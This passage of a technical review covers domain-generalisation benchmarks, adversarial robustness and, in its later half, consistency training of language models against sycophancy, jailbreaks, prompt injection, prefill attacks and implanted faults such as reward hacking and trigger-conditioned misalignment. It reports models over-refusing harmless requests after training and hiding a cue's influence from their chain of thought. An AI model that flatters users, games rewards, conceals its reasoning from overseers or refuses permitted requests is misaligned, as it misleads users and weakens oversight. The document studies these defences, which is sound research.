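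CORAL is the strongest candidate for an exception. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists averages over five DomainBed datasets of 64.6% for CORAL, 63.3% for plain training and 62.6% for DANN. But *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeated some of these experiments and got weaker results for CORAL. Its lead over plain training on Office-Home shrank from 2.2 points to 0.2, and on TerraIncognita a lead of 1.5 points became a deficit of 7.4 (41.6% against 49.0%). CORAL's score on TerraIncognita fell by six points between the two sets of runs, far more than the usual difference between methods.

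### Larger pretrained networks

Both benchmarks predate the large pretrained networks that developers now often start from. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports PACS results for plain linear classifiers on the features of such networks. Average accuracy was 98.6% with the largest version of CLIP, trained on pairs of images and captions, and 96.1% with the largest version of DINOv2, trained on images alone, compared with 85.7% for plain training in DomainBed. Changing the network added more than ten points on a dataset where no penalty had added as much as one point, and it left almost no room for further improvement.

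Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the test domains, because hundreds of millions of web images are likely to include sketches and cartoons. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* Before any further training, they measured how close CLIP placed each test image to the text of its correct label. They then trained on the source domains with various methods and sorted the results by that initial score. Accuracy was close to perfect on high-scoring images and could be almost zero on low-scoring ones, so an average over both groups mostly reflects what CLIP had already learned. Every method they evaluated struggled on the low-scoring images, and a recent leading method did slightly worse there than a combination of older ones. On the high-scoring images, some methods beat a model trained on the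 target domain.

*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) found that when the pretrained network was already strong, leading methods often lost nearly all their advantage over a linear classifier or did worse than it, though the paper's own method kept a clear lead. In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), CLIP averaged 70.3% over five datasets without further training and 74.3% after plain training, and the proposed method added another 4.7 points. That method merges models trained on the source domains, so its gain is not evidence that alignment penalties help.

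The contrastive method in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) is closer to the penalties here, because it draws together examples of the same class from different domains. It raised accuracy from 67.6% to 73.5% with all labels, and by 16.3 points with 5% of them. *ERM++* (2023) improved plain training itself by refining the training procedure, and reported a 15% gain over the ordinary version with a vision transformer.

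Two large benchmarks from 2026 cover more than photographs. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine sources such as video and sound. One of the nine methods they tested, JAT, applies gradient reversal, as DANN does, to the features of each source and to the combined features. The table gives average accuracy in new domains. The last column is for networks trained on the target domain itself.

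| Task | Plain training | JAT | Best method | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over plain training as marginal. That fits the sentiment task, but JAT beat plain training in all ten averages they report for training on several domains, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. This is some of the better recent evidence for an alignment penalty, although the tables omit the spread between runs and JAT never had the highest average. The ranking of methods also changed with the task. A method with a teacher copy and a gradient-consistency term was best on the kitchen actions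 in the table and worst on the motor faults, where it did worse than plain training.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. The experiments compared plain training with twelve other training objectives on four kinds of network. The other objectives rarely beat plain training consistently. Among single changes, those to the network's structure gave the clearest gains. Combinations of structure, pretraining and objective often did better than any single change, but which combination worked depended on the network and the domain shift.

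### Replies to the benchmarks

IRM can reasonably be defended on the grounds that most of these datasets don't contain the problem it addresses. It targets changes in the relation between image and label from one domain to the next, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in DomainBed only Coloured MNIST has such changes. In the other six datasets, the domain changes how the images look. On Coloured MNIST with oracle selection, IRM reached 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for plain training. On the other six datasets, it was 1.8 points behind plain training. This defence doesn't apply to CORAL or DANN, which are meant for differences in appearance.

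Measured gains can also depend on how models are selected. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models by their accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, IRM lost its lead on Coloured MNIST, scoring 51.8% against 52.0% for plain training, because the colour shortcut still works on those images. Napoli and Borin found a similar problem when choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a network saved during training. Selecting on source data achieved only 53% of the gain available from selecting with target labels when the dataset changed, and 26% when the phone's position on the body changed.

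*Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that selecting models on target data is the more realistic test, because few developers would deploy a model without checking it on a small target sample. If labelled target examples are available, however, they should be used to select the plain model too. In DomainBed, this "oracle" selection raised the score of plain training by 1.9 points, about as much as it raised CORAL's. Poor selection therefore lowers the scores of most methods, and it can explain why a penalty fails to beat plain training only if the penalty really improves some of the candidate models.

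The strongest results for alignment come from domain adaptation, where developers have unlabelled target data. Lalor and colleagues tested each of seven adaptation methods on five types of network that identify isotopes from gamma-ray spectra. Adaptation gave a statistically significant improvement in 30 of 35 cases on one real detector and 27 of 35 on the other, but in only 13 of 35 when the target was a second simulator. For comparison, networks trained on target labels scored 100% on the lanthanum bromide detector, and DANN closed 63% of the gap between them and the unadapted networks. On the second simulator, DANN closed 12% of the corresponding gap.

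These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the adapted networks started from the trained source networks, which had 100 tuning trials, and then received 100 more. The extra tuning is unlikely to explain an average gain of 15 points, but a comparison with equal numbers of trials would show how much it contributed.

The choice of baseline can also reverse a conclusion. In Zhang and colleagues' study of moods and stress, which tested models on a different year's data, adding generalisation penalties to a simple neural network gave small gains. But neither the penalties nor the adaptation methods beat models built from decision trees, which used no penalty, so the penalties would have looked successful if the study had compared only neural networks.

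### How much comes from the altered copies

In DomainBed, every method trained on the same altered images, so the small differences between methods reflect the penalties and not the alterations. Most papers on consistency losses introduce new alterations and a new loss together, but AugMix and the comparison of six distance measures, both described earlier, measure their effects separately. The table shows how much of the accuracy gain in each study came from the altered copies and how much came from the consistency loss.

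| Experiment | Gain from altered copies | Further gain from the loss | The loss's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 13.8 points | 1.9 points | 12% |
| AugMix, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 13.5 points | 3.9 points | 22% |
| Squared ℓ2, texture | 38.2 points | 2.9 points | 7% |
| Squared ℓ2, rotation | 33.7 points | 2.1 points | 6% |
| Squared ℓ2, contrast | 23.2 points | 5.7 points | 20% |

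The loss contributed between 6% and 22% of the total gain. This split slightly overstates the copies' share, because training on labelled copies already includes a consistency loss, as Dao and colleagues showed. The shares apply only when every image has a label.

Some recent work focuses on producing better training images. *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a text-to-image model to generate images that are difficult for the current classifier, and uses reference images for each class to keep them recognisable. It adds the generated images to the training data, updates the classifier and repeats the process.

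### From attacks to natural shifts

Adversarial training and domain generalisation use similar formulas, so success at one might carry over to the other. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested adversarially trained networks on images with noise, blur and other natural corruptions at the highest of five severity levels. The table gives accuracy for a small network (ResNet-18) and a larger one. The middle row shows adversarial training that also uses the original images but doesn't compare them with their attacked copies.

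| Training | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, larger | CIFAR-100, small | CIFAR-100, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.2% | 74.8% | 41.4% | 42.1% |
| With original images | 75.2% | 76.3% | 42.5% | 46.4% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 75.1% | 76.7% | 44.2% | 46.6% |

On the small network, TRADES and standard adversarial training are nearly equal on CIFAR-10. TRADES leads by up to 4.5 points in the other three columns. But the middle row comes within 0.4 points of TRADES in three of the four columns, so most of the advantage on the larger network may come from using the original images, and little from the consistency loss. The comparison includes no plainly trained network, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods helps against corruption.

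*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compared 20 adversarially trained networks with plainly trained ones on ImageNet. Both kinds kept roughly the same fraction of their clean accuracy on corrupted images. Because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, the adversarially trained networks did worse on corrupted images in absolute terms. They lost a larger fraction of their accuracy than plainly trained networks on ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. This suggests that adversarial training had made them rely more on cues such as the background. In contrast, an earlier review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), proposed adversarial robustness as a stand-in for robustness to some common corruptions.

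A simple model shows how adversarial training could make a classifier rely more on the background. Suppose one feature measures an animal's feet and averages 1 for turtles and −1 for tortoises. Another measures the background and, in most images, averages 2 for turtles and −2 for tortoises, with the same spread. An attacker who can move every feature by 1 can erase the average difference in the feet but only halve the difference in the background, so a classifier trained on such data will rely on the background. If the feet are easier to tell apart than the backgrounds, the attack instead makes the classifier rely more on the feet.

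Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse a model of this kind with linear classifiers. They find that, over a wide range of conditions, attacks with a limit on each feature can also reduce reliance on the background when its correlation with the label is only moderate. Their experiments use artificial data, so it is still unclear which case is typical of photographs.

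*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 706 adversarially robust models still resist attack when the data or the attack changes. It attacked images that were corrupted or came from other datasets, and also attacked ordinary test images in ways the models had not been trained against. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three of the models.

| Model | Ordinary test images | Shifted images | Unfamiliar attacks |
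|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| MART | 56.7% | 35.5% | 32.6% |
| Most robust on ordinary images | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |

TRADES lost 40% of its robust accuracy on the shifted images, but only 22% of its clean accuracy. The MART model kept its lead over TRADES, but the two use different network architectures, so the loss function may not be the reason. Across all CIFAR-10 models trained with the same kind of limit, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on shifted images and another 18 under unfamiliar attacks.

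Li and colleagues also found that robust accuracy on ordinary images predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones along a nearly straight line. They estimate from this line that existing approaches could reach at most 43% on shifted versions of ImageNet. More data, larger networks and stronger image alterations did little to lift models above the line, although a few adversarial training methods showed promise. Some methods fell far below it, including one that lost 46 points under random noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

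*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that accuracy on ordinary images predicts accuracy under many natural shifts, but not under attack, because plainly trained networks usually have almost no adversarial robustness however accurate they are. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) examined how far models exceed the accuracy predicted from their ordinary accuracy, and found that such gains on artificial corruptions or attacks were largely unrelated to gains on new photographs. The main exception was consistency between neighbouring video frames, where the correlation with robustness to corruptions reached 0.61.

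There is less evidence on whether consistency under ordinary alterations protects against attack, and it is discouraging. Tack and colleagues tried a consistency loss between unattacked copies, and it lowered robust accuracy. Rajput's penalty helped against random noise but showed no sign of helping against attack.

### Requirements for a fair comparison

The baseline needs the same network, pretraining, altered images and number of tuning trials as the method under test. A run with the altered copies but λ = 0 isolates the effect of the penalty. Even when budgets are equal, a small one puts methods with many hyperparameters at a disadvantage. *Moment Alignment* tried five hyperparameter settings per method instead of DomainBed's recommended 20 to save computation, and acknowledged that some methods may have performed below their best as a result.

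Researchers also have to fix the selection rule before they see the test results, and test it on datasets that did not influence its design. Zaveri describes a preliminary experiment that shows why. He first scored settings by an equal mix of average and worst accuracy over left-out domains, which gave no gain on PACS or on product reviews. After seeing these results, he reduced the weight on the worst domain. The new rule gained 0.3 points on PACS and lost 0.4 on the reviews, so someone who reported only PACS could have presented it as an improvement.

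Repeating only the final training run understates the uncertainty, because a method can also come out ahead through a lucky choice of settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore also repeated the tuning and the data splits. For pretrained networks, researchers should report results separately for images the network could already match to their labels and images it could not. To support a claim about several kinds of robustness, they need to report clean accuracy, accuracy on shifted data and accuracy under a strong attack for the same trained model, because a gain in one can come with a loss in another.

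## Consistency training of language models

A language model's answer can also depend on parts of its input that should not matter. Suppose a user asks which animal lives in the sea, (A) a tortoise or (B) a turtle, and the model correctly answers B. If the user adds "I think it's A", the model may switch to A. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user **sycophancy**. A **jailbreak** wraps a harmful request in other text so that the model answers it when it would otherwise refuse. In both cases the model behaves well on the clean prompt but badly when the prompt contains a **cue**, which is added text that should not change the answer.

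**Consistency training** penalises the difference between a model's responses to the clean prompt and the cued prompt, which form a pair like a photograph and its altered copy. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance and argues that similar objectives could reduce other faults, such as giving different answers to paraphrases of one question.

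The paired loss, the stop-gradient and the choice of layer all carry over from image models, but two conditions that made the loss fairly safe for images do not. First, developers of image models usually have labels for at least some of their data, whereas in consistency training of language models the only target is normally the model's own response to the clean prompt, which may be wrong. Second, changing the background of a turtle photo from sea to sand doesn't change the correct label, but a user's opinion in a prompt may be real evidence about the answer.

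### Matching the output text

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the first of these methods, **bias-augmented consistency training** (BCT), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*.

1. Give the model the clean prompt and sample a response. This usually includes a chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen answer.
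3. Fine-tune the model to write the response from step 1 when it gets the cued prompt.

Let x be the clean prompt, x̃ the cued prompt, and y the sampled response, which consists of tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss is

−Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x̃, earlier tokens of y)

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses the usual cross-entropy loss on the cued prompt x̃, with the model's own response to the clean prompt x as the target. The response is fixed, so the gradient flows only through the pass on x̃. Averaged over many sampled responses, the loss equals KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x̃)) plus a constant, where p₀ is the model before training. BCT is therefore a consistency loss with a stop-gradient on the clean side. Because p₀ stays frozen and responds differently to different prompts, a model that collapsed to the same output for every prompt could not reach a low loss.

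The random choice in step 2 matters because the model would learn to avoid whatever the user suggests if the cue were always a wrong answer.

Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on one kind of cue, in which the user suggests an answer. They tested it on new questions with nine kinds of cue. For most of these, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. They gave a control model the same amount of fine-tuning on its own responses to prompts without cues.

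| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| The prompt contains a wrongly labelled example | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The order of two options changes | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight kinds not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

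BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and that of untrained cues by 37% on average. The control achieved reductions of 28% and 12%, so part of the benefit came from extra training on the model's own text. When Chua and colleagues used one fixed wording of the cue instead of many paraphrases, the average reduction for untrained cues fell from 37% to 20%. BCT did not reduce the effect of option order, perhaps because that prompt contains no extra text to ignore.

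### Matching internal activations

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, keeps a vector for each token, called the **residual stream**, and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first tested whether matching the residual stream could work. As a small model, Gemma 2 2B, processed a cued prompt, they replaced its activations with those from the clean prompt. The share of questions on which it resisted the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activations at a single layer raised it to only 65%.

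Their method, **activation consistency training** (ACT), trains the model to produce such activations itself. The loss is the average, over layers and token positions, of

‖h_θ(x̃) − sg(h₀(x))‖²

where h is the residual stream, h₀ comes from the model before training, and sg marks the stop-gradient. The gradient flows through the cued prompt only, and the model writes no response during training. Matching every position made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues compare only the tokens with which both prompts end. They also found that the penalty had to be small, and used a weight of 10⁻⁴ where BCT had a weight of 1.

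*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two variants that act inside the layers. **MLP consistency training** compares each MLP's hidden activations on the clean and cued prompts, using 1 minus their cosine similarity as the penalty. For activations of (2, 1) and (1, 2), the cosine similarity is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. **Attention consistency training** uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how each head divides its attention among the tokens. Both variants freeze the original weights and train a small set of added weights in the attention layers. Switching off the added weights gives the clean reference, so one network serves as both teacher and student. Because the MLP weights are frozen, training can lower the MLP penalty only by changing the attention heads' outputs.

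### Training on the model's current answers

BCT trains on responses that the model wrote before training. Once in use, the model continues from its own words, which may lead somewhere the training text never went. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained on such fixed text memorise its surface form. In **on-policy consistency training**, the current model instead writes a response to the cued prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model scores every token of that response as if it had followed the clean prompt. The score for token t is

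δₜ = log p_θ(yₜ | x̃, earlier tokens) − log p₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Suppose the cue has raised the probability of answering "A" to 0.8, while the frozen copy gives it 0.1 without the cue. For "A", δ = ln 8 ≈ 2.08, and the update makes this answer less likely. For "B", with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, δ is about −1.50, and the update makes it more likely. The average of δ over the model's own samples is 1.36, which is KL(p_θ(·|x̃) ‖ p₀(·|x)), the reverse of the divergence in BCT. BCT's loss is large when the model fails to write what it would have written without the cue, whereas the on-policy loss is large when it writes something it would hardly ever have written without the cue.

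| Method | What it compares | Measure | Where the gradient flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | Response text | Cross-entropy | Through the cued prompt and the fixed response |
| ACT | Residual stream at the shared final tokens | Squared distance | Through the cued prompt |
| MLP variant | MLP activations at shared tokens | 1 − cosine | Through the cued prompt, into added attention weights |
| Attention variant | Attention patterns at shared tokens | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Through the cued prompt, into added attention weights |
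| On-policy | Token probabilities of the model's current response | Reverse KL | Through the cued prompt and the current response |

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large Google model, with its reasoning mode turned off. They trained separate models to reduce sycophancy and to resist jailbreaks. The table gives the results for Gemini. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last two rows show results on harmless requests that look harmful.

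| Test | No training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| MMLU accuracy after sycophancy training | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| Answered harmless requests, XSTest | 89.5% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Answered harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

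Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy equally well. That holds for the Gemma models. On Gemma 3 27B, for example, resistance rose from 67.8% to 80.1% with ACT and to 79.5% with BCT. On Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions, only BCT's gain exceeded the margin of error (3.2 points, compared with 0.7 for ACT).

BCT did far better against jailbreaks, but the model refused a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, nearly all of which it had answered before. These tests overstate how often ordinary users would be refused, since they seldom send such requests. Irpan and colleagues chose the training settings by a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and some other settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they did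 not test this.

The two methods also change the model differently. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between clean and cued activations, which ACT reduces, while ACT hardly lowered BCT's loss. Training Gemini with both losses gave about the same result as BCT alone, possibly because ACT's loss had a small weight and BCT's dominated.

### Reasoning models and lost capability

Newer models write long chains of thought, so BCT trains them to reproduce hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning for each example, which can damage other abilities. Han and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on science questions, mathematics and following instructions. Its scores fell by 15 to 35 points after sycophancy training on fixed responses, but stayed within about 7 points of the original after on-policy training. After BCT against jailbreaks, its accuracy was below 10% on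 all three tests, while on-policy training preserved much more of its accuracy.

The loss is not inevitable. BCT lowered Gemini's MMLU score by only 1.2 points, and Gautam and colleagues found almost no change in MMLU scores with any of their methods. But a model can answer a multiple-choice question in a few tokens, so the benchmark may not detect damage to longer reasoning.

On-policy training was also better at its main task. On average, the three original models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time. Training on fixed responses reduced this to 11.2%, and on-policy training reduced it to 8.1%. On-policy training takes more computation because the model has to write new responses at every step.

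Fixed sets of jailbreaks, like short attacks on image classifiers, can make a defence look stronger than it is. Han and colleagues therefore also trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. On-policy training stopped about 99% of these attacks. The paper's abstract reports an average of 87% for BCT, but its results section reports about 95%, so the size of on-policy training's advantage over BCT is uncertain.

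Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, used a similar test to compare BCT with ACT on five reasoning models. They applied ACT to only about six tokens, the markers between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reasoning, so its cost does not grow with the length of the reasoning. To protect normal behaviour, they added a second term:

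total loss = loss on harmful pairs + λ · loss on harmless prompts

The second term pairs each harmless prompt with itself, so the loss grows only if the trained model drifts from the original.

ACT was the stronger defence in most cases against attackers trained to target each model. Nearly every jailbreak succeeded against the undefended models, but ACT stopped almost all of them on three of the five models. In **prompt injection**, an attacker hides an instruction in data that the model is processing. On GPT-OSS-20B, the better defence against this attack depended on the test. In one benchmark of fixed injections, 4.4% succeeded against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. In another benchmark, which used a trained attacker, 57.4% succeeded against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. On Gemma 4 E4B, neither method was robust to prompt injection by a trained attacker. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT was more robust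 than ACT but reduced the model's accuracy on its normal tasks.

These results seem to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who found BCT much better against jailbreaks, but both findings can be true because Irpan and colleagues used fixed attacks on non-reasoning models. A developer therefore needs to know the kind of model and the kind of attacker before choosing whether to train for consistency in output text or in activations.

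### New threats

Gautam and colleagues applied BCT, ACT and their two variants to four further problems.

- **Harmful personas.** Some prompts lead a model to adopt the identity and views of a harmful historical figure. BCT and the MLP variant stopped this for all 44 personas tested, after training on only one. The MLP variant also made the model worse at discussing harmless figures.
- **Prefill attacks.** These tamper with the model's answer and leave the prompt unchanged. BCT reduced their effect to zero, while the three internal methods were of little use.
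- **Frustration.** After repeated rejection, Gemma 3 27B writes text that resembles emotional distress. BCT nearly eliminated such text, and the internal methods made it more common.
- **Conditional misalignment.** Some models that developers have fine-tuned on harmful data behave well by default but badly when a certain instruction from training returns. BCT brought the bad behaviour close to zero in three models.

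The internal methods fail on prefill attacks because each token's activations in a transformer depend only on that token and earlier ones. As Gautam and colleagues explain, tampering with the answer therefore leaves the activations on the prompt unchanged, so a loss that compares those activations has nothing to correct. Unlike BCT, which needs only a good response to copy, an internal loss needs a clean counterpart for each position it compares. A fault that develops over a long conversation has no such counterpart.

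They also tested whether training against one threat helps against others. All the models in the table started from Gemma 3 27B. Lower figures are better. The sycophancy score is relative to the untrained model, and the frustration score runs from 0 to 10.

| Trained against | Sycophancy | Successful jailbreaks | Frustration | Effect of prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
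| Sycophancy (MLP variant) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against frustration nearly doubled the success of jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but did not reduce jailbreaks (0.51 against 0.49). Irpan and colleagues had used BCT on Gemma 3 27B to reduce successful jailbreaks from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same set of harmful requests. The two studies used different training data and attacks, and the large gap between their results shows that BCT's success depends heavily on details other than the loss.

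### A target that may be wrong

Using the model's own responses as targets keeps the targets as good as the current model can make them. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on responses from the much older GPT-3.5, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic. But the method relies on the model responding well to the clean prompt. For their jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused in their clean form, and they warn that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

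Training a model to respond to cued prompts as it does to clean ones can make a fault more common if the fault appears more often in the clean responses. If a fault appears in 60% of responses to clean prompts and 40% of responses to cued prompts, perfect consistency with the clean responses raises the cued rate to 60%. If the clean rate is 10% and the cued rate is 60%, it lowers the cued rate to 10%.

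Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models in which they had deliberately implanted one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking**, in which the model exploits loopholes in how a task is scored.
- **Emergent misalignment**, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful text, such as risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour in other areas.
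- **Spurious correlations**, here between certain words in restaurant reviews and the rating.
- **Sycophancy**, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They applied seven methods, including BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model generates answers, then selects, filters, revises or scores them, and trains on the result. The last two columns give the average change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points.

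| Implanted fault | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The rise in sycophancy is statistically clear for ACT but not for BCT, where sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs. The apparent contradiction with the earlier results comes from a difference between the models. Those in the earlier studies mostly gave sound answers to clean prompts, whereas these models were already so sycophantic that even their responses to clean prompts often showed it.

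Africa and Mani first examined whether the selection of answers was the cause. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are faulty, and it trains on the higher-scoring of two. If faulty answers always score higher, the selected answer is faulty unless both are sound, which happens 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time. If faulty answers always score lower, the selected answer is faulty only when both are, which happens 0.3² = 9% of the time. If the score is unrelated to the fault, the rate stays at 30%. Africa and Mani prove that, in general, selection makes a fault more common when higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, and less common when they are less often faulty.

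In their data, however, the score was mostly unrelated to the fault, and training on a single answer without any selection worked about as well. They therefore attribute most of the effect to a shift in distribution. The texts that a consistency method produces differ as a group from the model's usual output, and training on these texts makes the model's output more like them, whichever answers the method picks. On this account, a brittle fault, one that appears only in certain contexts or in many different forms, disappears during training, while a stable fault persists and may grow stronger.

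When a small and a large model were given the same prompts, their responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where most responses followed one template of agreement and praise. This is only indirect evidence that the two faults differ in stability, because it compares two models rather than one model under changed prompts.

A control experiment supports part of the account. When models trained on one of their own answers per prompt, without selection or revision, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when models trained on the answer they were most confident in, and by 7.8 when they trained on a revision of their first draft. Africa and Mani conclude that training on the model's own text weakens brittle faults, while selection and revision strengthen sycophancy. Their conclusion about selection is hard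 to reconcile with their finding that scores were mostly unrelated to faults, and they leave the full causal account open.

The rise in sycophancy was also largely confined to models without the usual training on human preferences. For Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base models and lowered it by 0.2 points in the versions trained to follow instructions. A more general side effect was greater compliance with harmful requests. On a separate test scored from 0 to 1, average compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. All the faults were artificial, so the results are better evidence that developers need to retest a model after consistency training than of how much harm the training would do to a deployed model.

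### A cue that may be evidence

Suppose a model gives the answer "tortoise" a probability of 0.4 and "turtle" 0.6, and a user who is right 80% of the time says the answer is "tortoise". By Bayes' rule, the probability of "tortoise" should rise to (0.4 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73, but consistency training pushes it back to 0.4. This resembles the excessive invariance of image models, which ignore changes to an image that alter the right answer.

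In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested whether models learn to tell good cues from bad ones. They trained two small models on the same questions using BCT, ACT, the attention variant and a newer method called rate matching. Earlier evaluations of these methods had used only cues that named a wrong answer.

All four methods made wrong cues less effective, but correct cues lost at least as much influence. Gupta and colleagues added a cue to questions that the model got wrong without one, naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the model followed each kind of cue on more than half of these questions, and afterwards it followed both far less often. The drop for correct cues minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −0.02 to +0.07 across the methods. Gupta and colleagues counted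 a method as selective if helpful cues lost at most half as much influence as harmful ones. Measured over all cue positions, helpful cues lost at least 1.1 times as much.

A model minimises the training objective by ignoring every cue, which explains this result. The cue named a wrong answer in 80% of the training questions. Even when the cue named the right answer, the training target was the model's answer without the cue. For one of the models, that answer disagreed with the cue in 144 of 239 such cases.

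Gupta and colleagues then tried to fix the targets in one version of BCT by using the true labels. They kept targets that were right, corrected those where the cue was right and the model wrong, and dropped the rest. The method still did not distinguish between helpful and harmful cues, and both kept more of their influence. A more promising approach, which they cite from other work, is reinforcement learning on cues that are right half the time, with a reward for the correct answer whether the cue is right or wrong. The model then gains no advantage from always following cues or always ignoring them.

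The models' learned resistance to cues also depended on where the cue appeared. Every training cue came before the question. When the same cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention variant removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. BCT worked better on cues at the end if the training cues appeared in varied positions, as in Chua and colleagues' original recipe, but on one model this variation halved the benefit for cues at the start.

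The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. Gupta and colleagues used a small group of attention heads already known to carry cues to the answer. After training, they reset these heads to their values on the clean prompt, which corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Consistency training thus seems to weaken the influence of cues without removing the mechanism. This is compatible with Gautam and colleagues' conclusion that BCT changes the model in a different direction from the internal methods, since different changes can weaken the same signal.

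The study covers only models with 2 and 8 billion parameters that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and some analyses were not planned in advance. Larger models that reason before answering might weigh a cue better.

### Influence that the model no longer mentions

Developers often read a model's chain of thought to check why it gave an answer, and BCT can make this check less reliable. The target response comes from a prompt without a cue, so it never mentions one, and training penalises the model for mentioning the cue as well as for being influenced by it. The model may then stop mentioning a cue that still influences it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this **obfuscation** in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*.

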